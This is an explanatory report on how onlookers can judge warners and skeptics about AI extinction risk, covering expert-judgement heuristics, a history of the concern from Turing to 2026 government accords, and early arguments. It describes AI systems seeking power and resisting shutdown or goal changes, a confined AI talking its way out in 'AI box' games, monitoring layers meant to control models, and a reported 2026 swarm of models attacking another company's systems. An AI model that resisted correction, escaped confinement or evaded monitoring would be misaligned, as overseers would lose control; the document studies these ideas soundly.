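# Judging outsiders on AI risk: the early warners, the later skeptics and the tests applied to both

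## Rules of thumb for judging dissenters, and the claims at issue

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems act against human intentions and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In the 2000s, most people who promoted this concern worked outside academic AI research. Leading AI laboratories, prize-winning researchers and governments now voice it too, and some who reject it present themselves as the new dissenters. In both periods, onlookers who could not settle the technical question have had to decide how seriously to take people who disagree with the experts of the day.

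A dissent heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging dissenters, such as checking their degrees or asking how earlier warnings of the same kind turned out. In this report, a warner is someone who argues that AI risk is serious, and a skeptic is someone who doubts it. Skeptics doubt either that AI will become capable enough (capability skeptics) or that capable AI leads to catastrophe (danger skeptics).

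### Judging people when the arguments are out of reach

For a reader with enough time and training, the better course is to read the arguments and decide on their merits. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explained why this so often fails for everybody else. An expert's case consists largely of statements that only specialists can check, which Goldman calls esoteric. A layperson may understand such a statement and still be unable to tell whether it is true, how strongly it supports the conclusion, or which objections the expert has left out. The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, similarly concluded while covering the Covid-19 pandemic that journalists often lack the competence to assess directly what their expert sources tell them, yet have to decide whom to quote.

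The problem is an old one. Goldman traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Goldman's own version has a novice facing two rival experts, and he lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments that each rival gives for their own view and against the other's;
- agreement from other experts;
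- appraisals of the rivals' expertise by third parties, including formal credentials;
- the rivals' interests and biases;
- the rivals' track records.

The list includes arguments, even though the novice cannot check most of their premises, because a debate also shows how well each side responds to the other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching. Neil Levy (2024) goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He thinks a well-prepared debater on climate change will always come across better than a genuine expert who doesn't also debate well.

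Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since universities certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the certifiers consider fundamental. A degree is therefore good evidence that someone knows a field, but much weaker evidence in a dispute about whether the field's fundamentals are right.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson can often find out who paid for a study. A bias shared by a whole research community is harder to spot, because the other researchers a layperson might ask about it have the same bias.

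Track records may be the best evidence of the five, in Goldman's view, though it is puzzling how a novice could check an expert's past answers without knowing the subject. Goldman answers that a statement only experts can assess now can become checkable by others later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anybody in the street there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right in advance, especially when there are many possible answers and luck is an unlikely explanation, probably has knowledge that the novice lacks. But novices seldom have a record to look at.

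Levy accepts that people use these five kinds of evidence and that the criteria separate reliable experts from unreliable ones. But he argues that novices can only extend the trust they already have. People who trust climate contrarians can run through the same list and find their own side ahead, because it has fluent debaters, scientists who agree with it, and an explanation (groupthink) for the majority on the other side. Scientists constantly rely on each other for good reasons, so rebutting the charge of groupthink requires knowing how much they ought to do so in that field. The objection seems strong against debating performance and head-counts, but weaker against a record of predictions about public events, although people can still dispute which predictions to count.

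### Three senses of "outsider"

Much of the argument over warners and skeptics depends on whether they are outsiders, a word people use in three senses. An outsider may lack credentials in the relevant field, lack an institutional post in it, or reject the views its members accept.

A person can easily be an outsider in one of these ways and not in the others. Albert Einstein had a scientific education in 1905 but worked at a patent office, so he was an outsider because of his job. Jacques Benveniste, a French immunologist, had the training and directed a laboratory at his country's national institute of health and medical research, and became an outsider only because of his views. Maurice Finocchiaro (2015) describes the case in *The Argument Form “Appeal to Galileo”*. In 1988 Benveniste and twelve co-authors reported in *Nature* that a substance still triggered an allergic reaction in blood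 samples after 60 and even 120 successive tenfold dilutions, although about 24 would leave a single molecule. The journal sent investigators to the laboratory, and the effect disappeared when they hid from the researchers which samples were which.

Each condition removes a different item on Goldman's list. A dissenter without credentials lacks one kind of third-party appraisal. One without a post may get less scrutiny from colleagues, but has no employer whose interests might bias the work. One whose views the field rejects lacks, by definition, agreement from other experts.

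It is also hard to say which field is the relevant one. Levy separates dissent within a field from dissent by genuine experts in another field, and philosophers call confident judgements outside one's own expertise "epistemic trespassing". Arguments about AI risk draw on machine learning, economics, computer security and philosophy. A professor of machine learning is an insider on how training works but may be trespassing when judging whether governments would react in time.

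### The Galileo gambit

Benveniste never accepted the investigators' verdict, and increasingly viewed himself as a new Galileo. People use the Galileo gambit when they infer that they are probably right because the establishment ridicules or opposes them, as it opposed Galileo. *The Galileo Gambit* (2005), a blog post about promoters of alternative medicine, describes a common form, in which a promoter lists great discoverers whom the authorities mocked and implies that the promoter's own theory belongs at the end of the list. ScienceUpFirst's *Misinformer tactic the Galileo gambit* illustrates the logical error with a parallel argument: Steve is tall and wears blue socks; I am tall; therefore I wear blue socks.

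People remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget nearly all of the others, so the remembered cases are a biased sample and don't show how often dissenters are right. Carl Sagan replied to talk of laughed-at geniuses that people "also laughed at Bozo the clown", a line that Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces to his book *Broca's Brain* (1980). A physicist's post, *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), argues that in modern science the ridiculed lone genius almost never wins. Einstein's colleagues took him seriously almost at once, and the writer can think of only one modern candidate, Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift. The writer gives no count and admits to knowing little about Wegener's case. The post is therefore one scientist's impression, which supports the claim that such wins are rare but not any particular rate.

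People make the same sampling error in ordinary arguments about experts. Time describes an April 2025 episode of Joe Rogan's podcast in which the comedian Dave Smith defended uncredentialed commentators by citing Covid-19. He thought outsiders like himself had done better than the experts on school closures and the origin of the virus. Even if both examples hold, one would still want to know how many outsiders made confident claims in those years and were wrong.

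Finocchiaro thinks critics are sometimes too quick to call the appeal to Galileo a fallacy. He builds on Marianne Doury's study of about thirty French television debates, from 1988 to 1993, on astrology, parapsychology and similar subjects. Doury found that the appeal is an argument from analogy. In its strong version the conclusion is that the audience should accept the disputed claim, and in its moderate version only that they should suspend judgement. The people who make the appeal usually offer some likeness beyond unpopularity, for instance that their critics have religious or financial motives. Finocchiaro therefore thinks critics should examine the likeness and ask whether the new case resembles Galileo's more than it resembles N-rays or cold fusion, two announced discoveries that gained some acceptance before they were discredited. Finocchiaro also found the appeal on both sides of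 the climate debate, which is a reason not to treat it as one side's habit.

### How far a sign should move an estimate

Finocchiaro's advice leaves open how much a good likeness is worth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work it out. In odds form it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds before the evidence usually come from a base rate, the share of cases in a comparison group, called the reference class, that turned out a given way.

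In an invented example, one of every 100 dissenting claims in some field is true, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. Some marker, such as the dissenter replying to critics in detail, appears in 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Seeing the marker changes the odds to 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3/102, or about 3%. Even with a fairly good marker, the claim is still almost certainly wrong. A direct count gives the same answer, since among 10,000 claims, 60 of the 100 true ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 false ones show the marker, so about 3% of the claims with the marker are true.

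The result in that example depends mostly on the base rate. If 30 claims in 100 were true, the same marker would raise the probability that a claim is true to about 56%. People who argue about whether a dissenter "sounds like a crank" are often disagreeing about the base rate without noticing.

A crank marker is a visible trait, such as grandiose claims or refusal of criticism, that people think is more common among false dissenting claims than true ones. If they are right, its likelihood ratio is below 1. To count expert ridicule in a claim's favor, as the Galileo gambit does, one would have to show that the experts in question laugh at true dissenting claims more often than at false ones. If they don't, the likelihood ratio for ridicule is at most 1, and it gives the claim no support.

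Several signs together can move an estimate a long way. Three signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would turn odds of 1 to 99 into 27 to 99, or about 21%. But the ratios can be multiplied like this only if the signs are independent of each other, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Goldman explains why in what may be the most useful point in his paper. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis and expert Y turns out to believe it too. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by a second ratio, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds if Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true.

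Y's agreement with X carries weight when Y could have caught a mistake by X, for example through a separate experiment or a serious attempt to refute X's reasons. A small group whose members reached their view separately can therefore outweigh a larger one whose members copied theirs.

### Seven claims inside "AI risk"

None of this can start until it is clear which claim a warner or a skeptic is making, and "AI risk" bundles together at least seven:

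1. Human-level AI is feasible and would be momentous. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011), took "human-level" to mean matching or exceeding people's mental performance in virtually every area of interest, which ruled out IBM's Watson, a machine that could play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and do little else.
2. It could come within decades. This is stronger than what Salamon and Muehlhauser proposed to argue, which was a significant probability within a century.
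3. Progress would be sudden and confined to one project. The sudden part is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors or themselves, and the rest of the claim is that whoever gets there first leaves all rivals behind.
4. Capable systems would tend to seek power and self-preservation whatever their goals. Resources help with almost any goal, and a system that someone has switched off can pursue none, so a good planner has a reason to want both even if nobody built that wish in.
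5. Intended goals are hard to instil. People struggle to state exactly what they want, and training may produce something other than what the trainers had in mind; the resulting mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend is misalignment.
6. Catastrophe is the likely default. Without unusual effort or luck, misaligned systems would permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone.
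7. The proposed remedies would help. These range from technical research on alignment to an international treaty that halts work on superintelligence.

The claims also have different origins. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, credits the worry about runaway self-improvement to the statistician I. J. Good in 1966, and the worry about "the purpose put into the machine" to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. The list of claims deliberately omits misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates two routes to extinction, one through accidents and misuse, such as the design of a lethal pathogen, and the other through systems with goals of their own. A terrorist who uses AI to design a working pathogen gets the result he intended, so misuse is a different danger and would have to be judged on other evidence.

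Others have divided the argument differently. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses six premises, each conditional on the ones before: (1) by 2070 people will be able to build powerful planning systems; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones; (4) people will deploy some systems that seek power; (5) this power-seeking will disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges those premises and lists separately goal-directedness and a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in use. The seven claims above are coarser, but they separate points on which warners have been right or wrong independently.

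Carlsmith's views show why that is worth doing. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called even the lower figure disturbing and is plainly a warner, but he did not hold claim 6 as worded for the period to 2070. He also did not rest his case on claim 3, since he did not consider a sudden or concentrated take-off essential to it. Showing that progress is gradual would badly weaken some warners' arguments but leave his mostly intact.

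A chain of premises also weakens quickly. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six conditional premises an 80% chance ends up at 26% for the conclusion, having agreed with every step. (Carlsmith himself cautions readers about putting numbers on long arguments.)

The claims can also fail separately in the other direction. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kraus doubts that they have established claim 5 in the extreme form they need. They rely on an analogy with evolution, which gave humans cravings that no longer serve survival, but he objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it and run tests. He also argues that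 claim 6 could fail even if claim 5 holds, because intelligence is not the same as power. Other AI systems, he says, could monitor a misaligned one, and biolabs and AI companies could tighten their security.

The book's authors reply that the other systems might collude, and that methods that work on an AI too weak to kill anyone may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. Kraus answers that this assumes a sharp divide between weak and strong AIs, which is close to the "sudden" half of claim 3. He doesn't conclude that the skeptics are right, since he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

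Claim 7 is the least closely tied to the others. A person can be entirely right about the danger and still propose something useless or harmful, and a treaty could be good policy for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Some evidence suggests that real disputes divide along these lines. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and sorted each premise as a fact, forecast, definition, causal belief or value. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction. When they paired optimists with pessimists, the two contradicted each other outright in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for disputes about jobs. The disagreements over extinction came mainly from forecasts and causal beliefs.

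For example, they compare two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. The two agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to emerge, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. He also rejects claim 3, because he expects advances to spread too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The sample is one podcast's guest list and covers what people said, which may differ from why they believe it. Even so, judging "the skeptics" or "the doomers" as a block would miss where these two disagree.

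### Acceptance and vindication

Acceptance is the spread of a view among experts, firms or governments, whether or not it is true. Vindication is later evidence that the view was true. In Goldman's eclipse example, any number of people may accept the astronomer's prediction in 2129, but it can't be vindicated until the day of the predicted eclipse.

Acceptance can still count as evidence, to the extent that the people who came to accept a view could have found a mistake in it. A laboratory that adopts the warners' view after running its own experiments provides much stronger evidence than one that adopts it because its founders read the warners' essays. Each claim also has to be judged separately. The early arrival of powerful AI counts in favour of claims 1 and 2. It may also make it more important whether claim 5 is true, but it isn't evidence for that claim.

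The tests appear in roughly the order in which an onlooker could have applied them. After a short history of how the concern spread, the first tests cover the quality of the early arguments, given what people could know in the 2000s, and the charge that the concern was crankery or a cult. The next tests cover the base rate from earlier warnings about technology, the state of expert opinion, and the suspicion that money and social networks explain why the concern gained acceptance. Scores for the predictions follow. The last part applies the same tests to the skeptics who now claim the status of dissenters, so that readers can compare the results for both sides.

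## How concern about AI moved from mailing lists to governments

Most of the people who organised concern about AI risk in the 2000s were outsiders in at least one of the three senses. But three established scientists had already voiced versions of the same worry between 1951 and 1965.

### Established scientists, 1951 to 1965

In 1951 Alan Turing, a mathematician at the University of Manchester whose theoretical work underlies the modern computer, gave a talk titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. He expected that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. He therefore thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him, from a radio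 talk of the same year, as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger because they assumed that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed past games to adjust the weight it gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer could in principle work out why it had made its moves, but perhaps only long after the game.

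Wiener thought this delay became dangerous when the machine was fast and its makers had stated its goal badly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before he learned he should have stopped it. A machine that learned to fight from a war game could win on points in a war the country did not survive, if the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that people had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really desired. This is close to the modern form of claim 5 on the list of seven, that intended goals are hard to instil.

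Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. Samuel knew the checkers example best, and he rejected the conclusion Wiener drew from it. A novice in 1960 would have found highly qualified people on both sides.

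The third scientist was the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published his paper, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

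That proviso was a small part of the paper, most of which sets out a theory of how brains store meaning. Good also wanted the machine built, and opened by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. *Good 1964* reproduces his note that the paper grew out of talks at a University of California conference in 1962 and at the AI sessions of an engineers' meeting in 1963, so he was not writing for a fringe audience.

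Turing, Wiener and Good were not outsiders by training or position. Their statements show that a well-placed scientist could reach the idea decades before anyone organised around it. They are weaker evidence that the idea was right, because Arthur Samuel's reply shows that specialists disputed it and because the three did not reach it independently. Good knew Turing, and both Turing and Wiener cited the novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines supplanting people in 1863.

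For the next 35 years, mainly individual authors wrote about the subject, and some of them welcomed the prospect. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 thought human-level machines were feasible within fifty years and called them humanity's "mind children". It also lists a worried essay from 2000 by the computer scientist Bill Joy.

### Mailing lists, two institutes and a blog

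Organised concern about AI grew out of transhumanism, a movement whose members hope to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. In the 1990s, transhumanists who called themselves extropians ran an email list, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all posted to it. Yudkowsky later started his own list, SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how extreme a future a person could contemplate calmly.

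In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky was 20 and had attended neither high school nor university, which made him an outsider in all three senses. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's stated mission until 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its emphasis later moved to reducing the risk from an unfriendly one. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

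Academics would not have recognised some of the early work as research. In 2002 Yudkowsky began running "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined AI in a text conversation and a volunteer tried not to let it out. In the first three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, the volunteer let the AI out. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so nobody else could check how he had done it.

Bostrom was an outsider to computer science, but he had a doctorate in philosophy and a post at the University of Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In 2003 he had published the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything else, including people, into material for them. Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial content of the forum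 *LessWrong*. The rationalist community formed around these two sites.

A few people reached similar conclusions by another route. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, discussed the risk at some length in a 2004 book on catastrophes. A 2013 MIRI blog post described his analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, though consistent with their basic points. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement from one such author counts for more than agreement from another regular on the mailing lists. Posner also had a different danger in mind, that machines would become self-aware and reconsider their goals.

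The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson watched all this for years without being persuaded. In *Book Review* (2019), he recalls that he had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006. He regarded paperclip-making AIs as a distraction from climate change, and what he saw as the group's "cultier aspects" repelled him. By 2019 he had become much more sympathetic, partly because machine learning had progressed rapidly and he had found research papers on AI risk interesting. He was also influenced by the blogger Scott Alexander's writing and by the support rationalists gave him during an online controversy, though he notes that this support was not evidence about whether anyone would build a dangerous AI. He still did not know whether the risk was worth worrying about. A former SL4 reader who commented on the review recalled the mailing list with "horror" and thought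 its participants had known nothing.

### *Superintelligence* and the AI researchers

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's leading textbook, was the first prominent AI researcher to take up the cause publicly. He discussed the risk on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared. In spring 2014 he and three eminent physicists with no credentials in AI, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article warning that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

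Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed a few months later. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might gain a decisive advantage over them, and that its makers would have to work out how to control it beforehand. The book brought the idea to a wide public, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it.

Many AI researchers were unimpressed by the book, and some dismissed it as philosophy. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about such AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had led the development of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which is the method behind today's systems. All three played down the danger in those years. Bengio soon came to think that a few people should study the problem, although there were more urgent ones.

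Russell replied to such critics in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020) quotes several of the exchanges. Russell answered Ng that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a response. The right time to begin depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on how far off the danger is. He was more surprised by a report in which a Stanford-based panel of AI experts wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He objected that they gave no argument for this, and he suspected them of tribalism, an instinct to defend their field against a perceived attack. Here a warner applied a debunking explanation to skeptics. It may be accurate, but researchers could have defended their field in the same way against a false alarm.

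Alexander thought Russell's *Human Compatible* was important partly because it proved that a top AI scientist now considered the subject worth a book. He called it "bizarrely normal" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book". Russell was better qualified than Bostrom but, as Alexander points out, he also argued for something much weaker than the scenarios Bostrom concentrated on, and did not assume a very fast take-off. A reader could therefore accept Russell's case without accepting claim 3, the sudden leap by a single project.

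Skeptics and believers had also moved closer on what to do. Russell ended his chapter on the debate with a joke from Alexander's blog that both sides wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem without anyone panicking or banning research.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, brought AI researchers and warners together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed the open letter that came out of it, as did Russell and Bostrom. The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to ensure that systems do what people want. They did not mention extinction. Someone who thought Bostrom was badly mistaken could sign in good conscience, so the signatures show agreement on a research topic and little more.

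### Companies founded by people who knew the arguments

The ideas reached some company founders before most professors. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, four years before *Superintelligence* was published. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and had joined discussions on the SL4 mailing list. In a 2011 interview for *LessWrong*, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

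Sam Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. That December he, Musk and several AI researchers launched OpenAI. Dario Amodei worked there until about the end of 2020, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic. Amodei had earlier co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which presented AI risk to machine-learning researchers mainly as a problem of accidents. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up.

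These founders knew the warners' arguments and concluded that careful people should build the technology themselves, a conclusion many warners rejected. The Singularity Institute had begun from much the same idea. How far donors and career networks explain the connections is a question for the test of money and social ties. Large AI companies did not invent the danger to advertise their products, since the mailing lists and the Singularity Institute came a decade or more before any of the three companies, but a company may still use an older idea for its own ends.

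### The turn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and Bengio and Russell signed it. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. He no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason was that many copies of a digital model can pool what each has learned, which human brains cannot do.

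On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a single sentence calling on the world to treat the danger that AI could cause human extinction as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Bostrom, as well as the heads of OpenAI (Altman), Google DeepMind (Hassabis) and Anthropic (Amodei).

The statement's brevity helped to attract signatories, but it limits what readers can infer from their signatures. It included no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so a person worried mainly about misuse could sign beside one worried about misalignment. Signing commits a person to thinking the risk is large enough to deserve priority, which is a much weaker view than claim 6, that catastrophe is the likely default. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and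 continued to call such fears misplaced.

By then, "outsider" no longer described the best-known warners in the sense of credentials, as a comparison of five of them shows.

| Warner | Training | Post at the time | Standing of the view among AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Mathematics | University of Manchester | No established field yet |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | None formal | Institute he co-founded | Outside the field's debates |
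| Bostrom, 2014 | Philosophy | University of Oxford | Widely dismissed |
| Russell, 2014 | Computer science | University of California, Berkeley | Unusual for a leading researcher |
| Hinton, 2023 | Artificial intelligence | University of Toronto, after leaving Google | Openly disputed among leaders |

In an interview quoted in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), Hinton said the biggest change of recent years was the arrival of people warning about AI "who are hard to dismiss". His example was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had travelled to China with him to explain the danger to the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai.

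Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, even though governments were more interested than ever in the AI risks it studied.

### What governments took up

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and named both misuse and control problems arising from misalignment. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, but did not mention extinction. At about the same time, Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

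Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and stressed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with similar priorities. Governments can handle these dangers more easily than misalignment because they already have agencies and laws for weapons and crime. The British institute changed less than its new name suggests, since it kept studying loss of control and launched a fund for alignment research that July.

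The change went further in Washington, where President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House colleague, said the idea of imminent human-level AI was "now effectively proven wrong". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that several warners said their case had never depended on human-level AI being imminent. A weak product launch is slight evidence against claim 2, that human-level AI could come within decades.

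The administration did act on security. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the renamed centre assess their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Newsday reports that an executive order in June set up a voluntary process for laboratories to share their most advanced cyber models.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's models attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei cited the attack in an essay that September calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman supported him. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and saying that the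 only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that alarm about AI was excessive.

By now the heads of leading laboratories were warning about AI and President Trump was dismissing the warning, which makes it hard to say who "the establishment" was. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to disparage their business sense, but under Goldman's test of interests, a warning is more credible if it would cost the speaker money than if it would earn them money, unless the rules would hurt smaller rivals more.

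Fifteen days later, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed to monitor alignment as well as cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that their models do not break into other systems. The accord therefore brought back part of the original concern, two weeks after Trump had called the fear a hoax.

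The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories acknowledged that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

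On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Bostrom had used the word in his title only for machines far beyond human ability, but the American government now applied it to all AI. Anthropic came closer to the older meaning in its leaked share prospectus, which warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

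In November Trump told *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and said, "I don't mind guardrails". He did not want rules that would put the United States far behind China, and Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* that it was unclear how much regulation he would accept. He had earlier denied the danger and now tolerated some precautions, but he did not endorse the claim that AI might escape human control.

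The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put that claim at the centre of a call for international agreement. In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, he asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

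## Judging the early arguments on what was known in the 2000s

Someone who came across the warners between about 2000 and 2012 could not have known how well deep learning would work, or that Hinton would change his mind. To judge the early arguments fairly, a reader has to use only what a careful observer could have found at the time. That included a handful of serious papers, a series of bad forecasts on some of the same people's websites, the views of a panel of leading AI researchers, and a long critique by a charity evaluator.

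### Four arguments in print

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) introduced the paperclip maximiser and briefly set out the whole case. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that human-level AI might be a long way off, but that the step from there to superintelligence might take days rather than years. The first such system could probably thwart any attempt to stop it, so the future would depend on the goal its makers had given it. They might be unable to correct a mistake in that goal afterwards, because a system whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to resist a change of goal that would mean fewer paperclips.

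Bostrom called this a "cartoonish sketch", and an attentive reader could have found several weaknesses in it. The last step looked much easier to him than the earlier ones, but he gave no reason. He expected a system with a friendly goal to stay friendly but didn't say how anyone would write such a goal down. He also thought a confined AI might talk its way out, and cited Yudkowsky's AI-box games as "preliminary experimental evidence". Yudkowsky had played only two of them by then, both in private, so they were very weak evidence.

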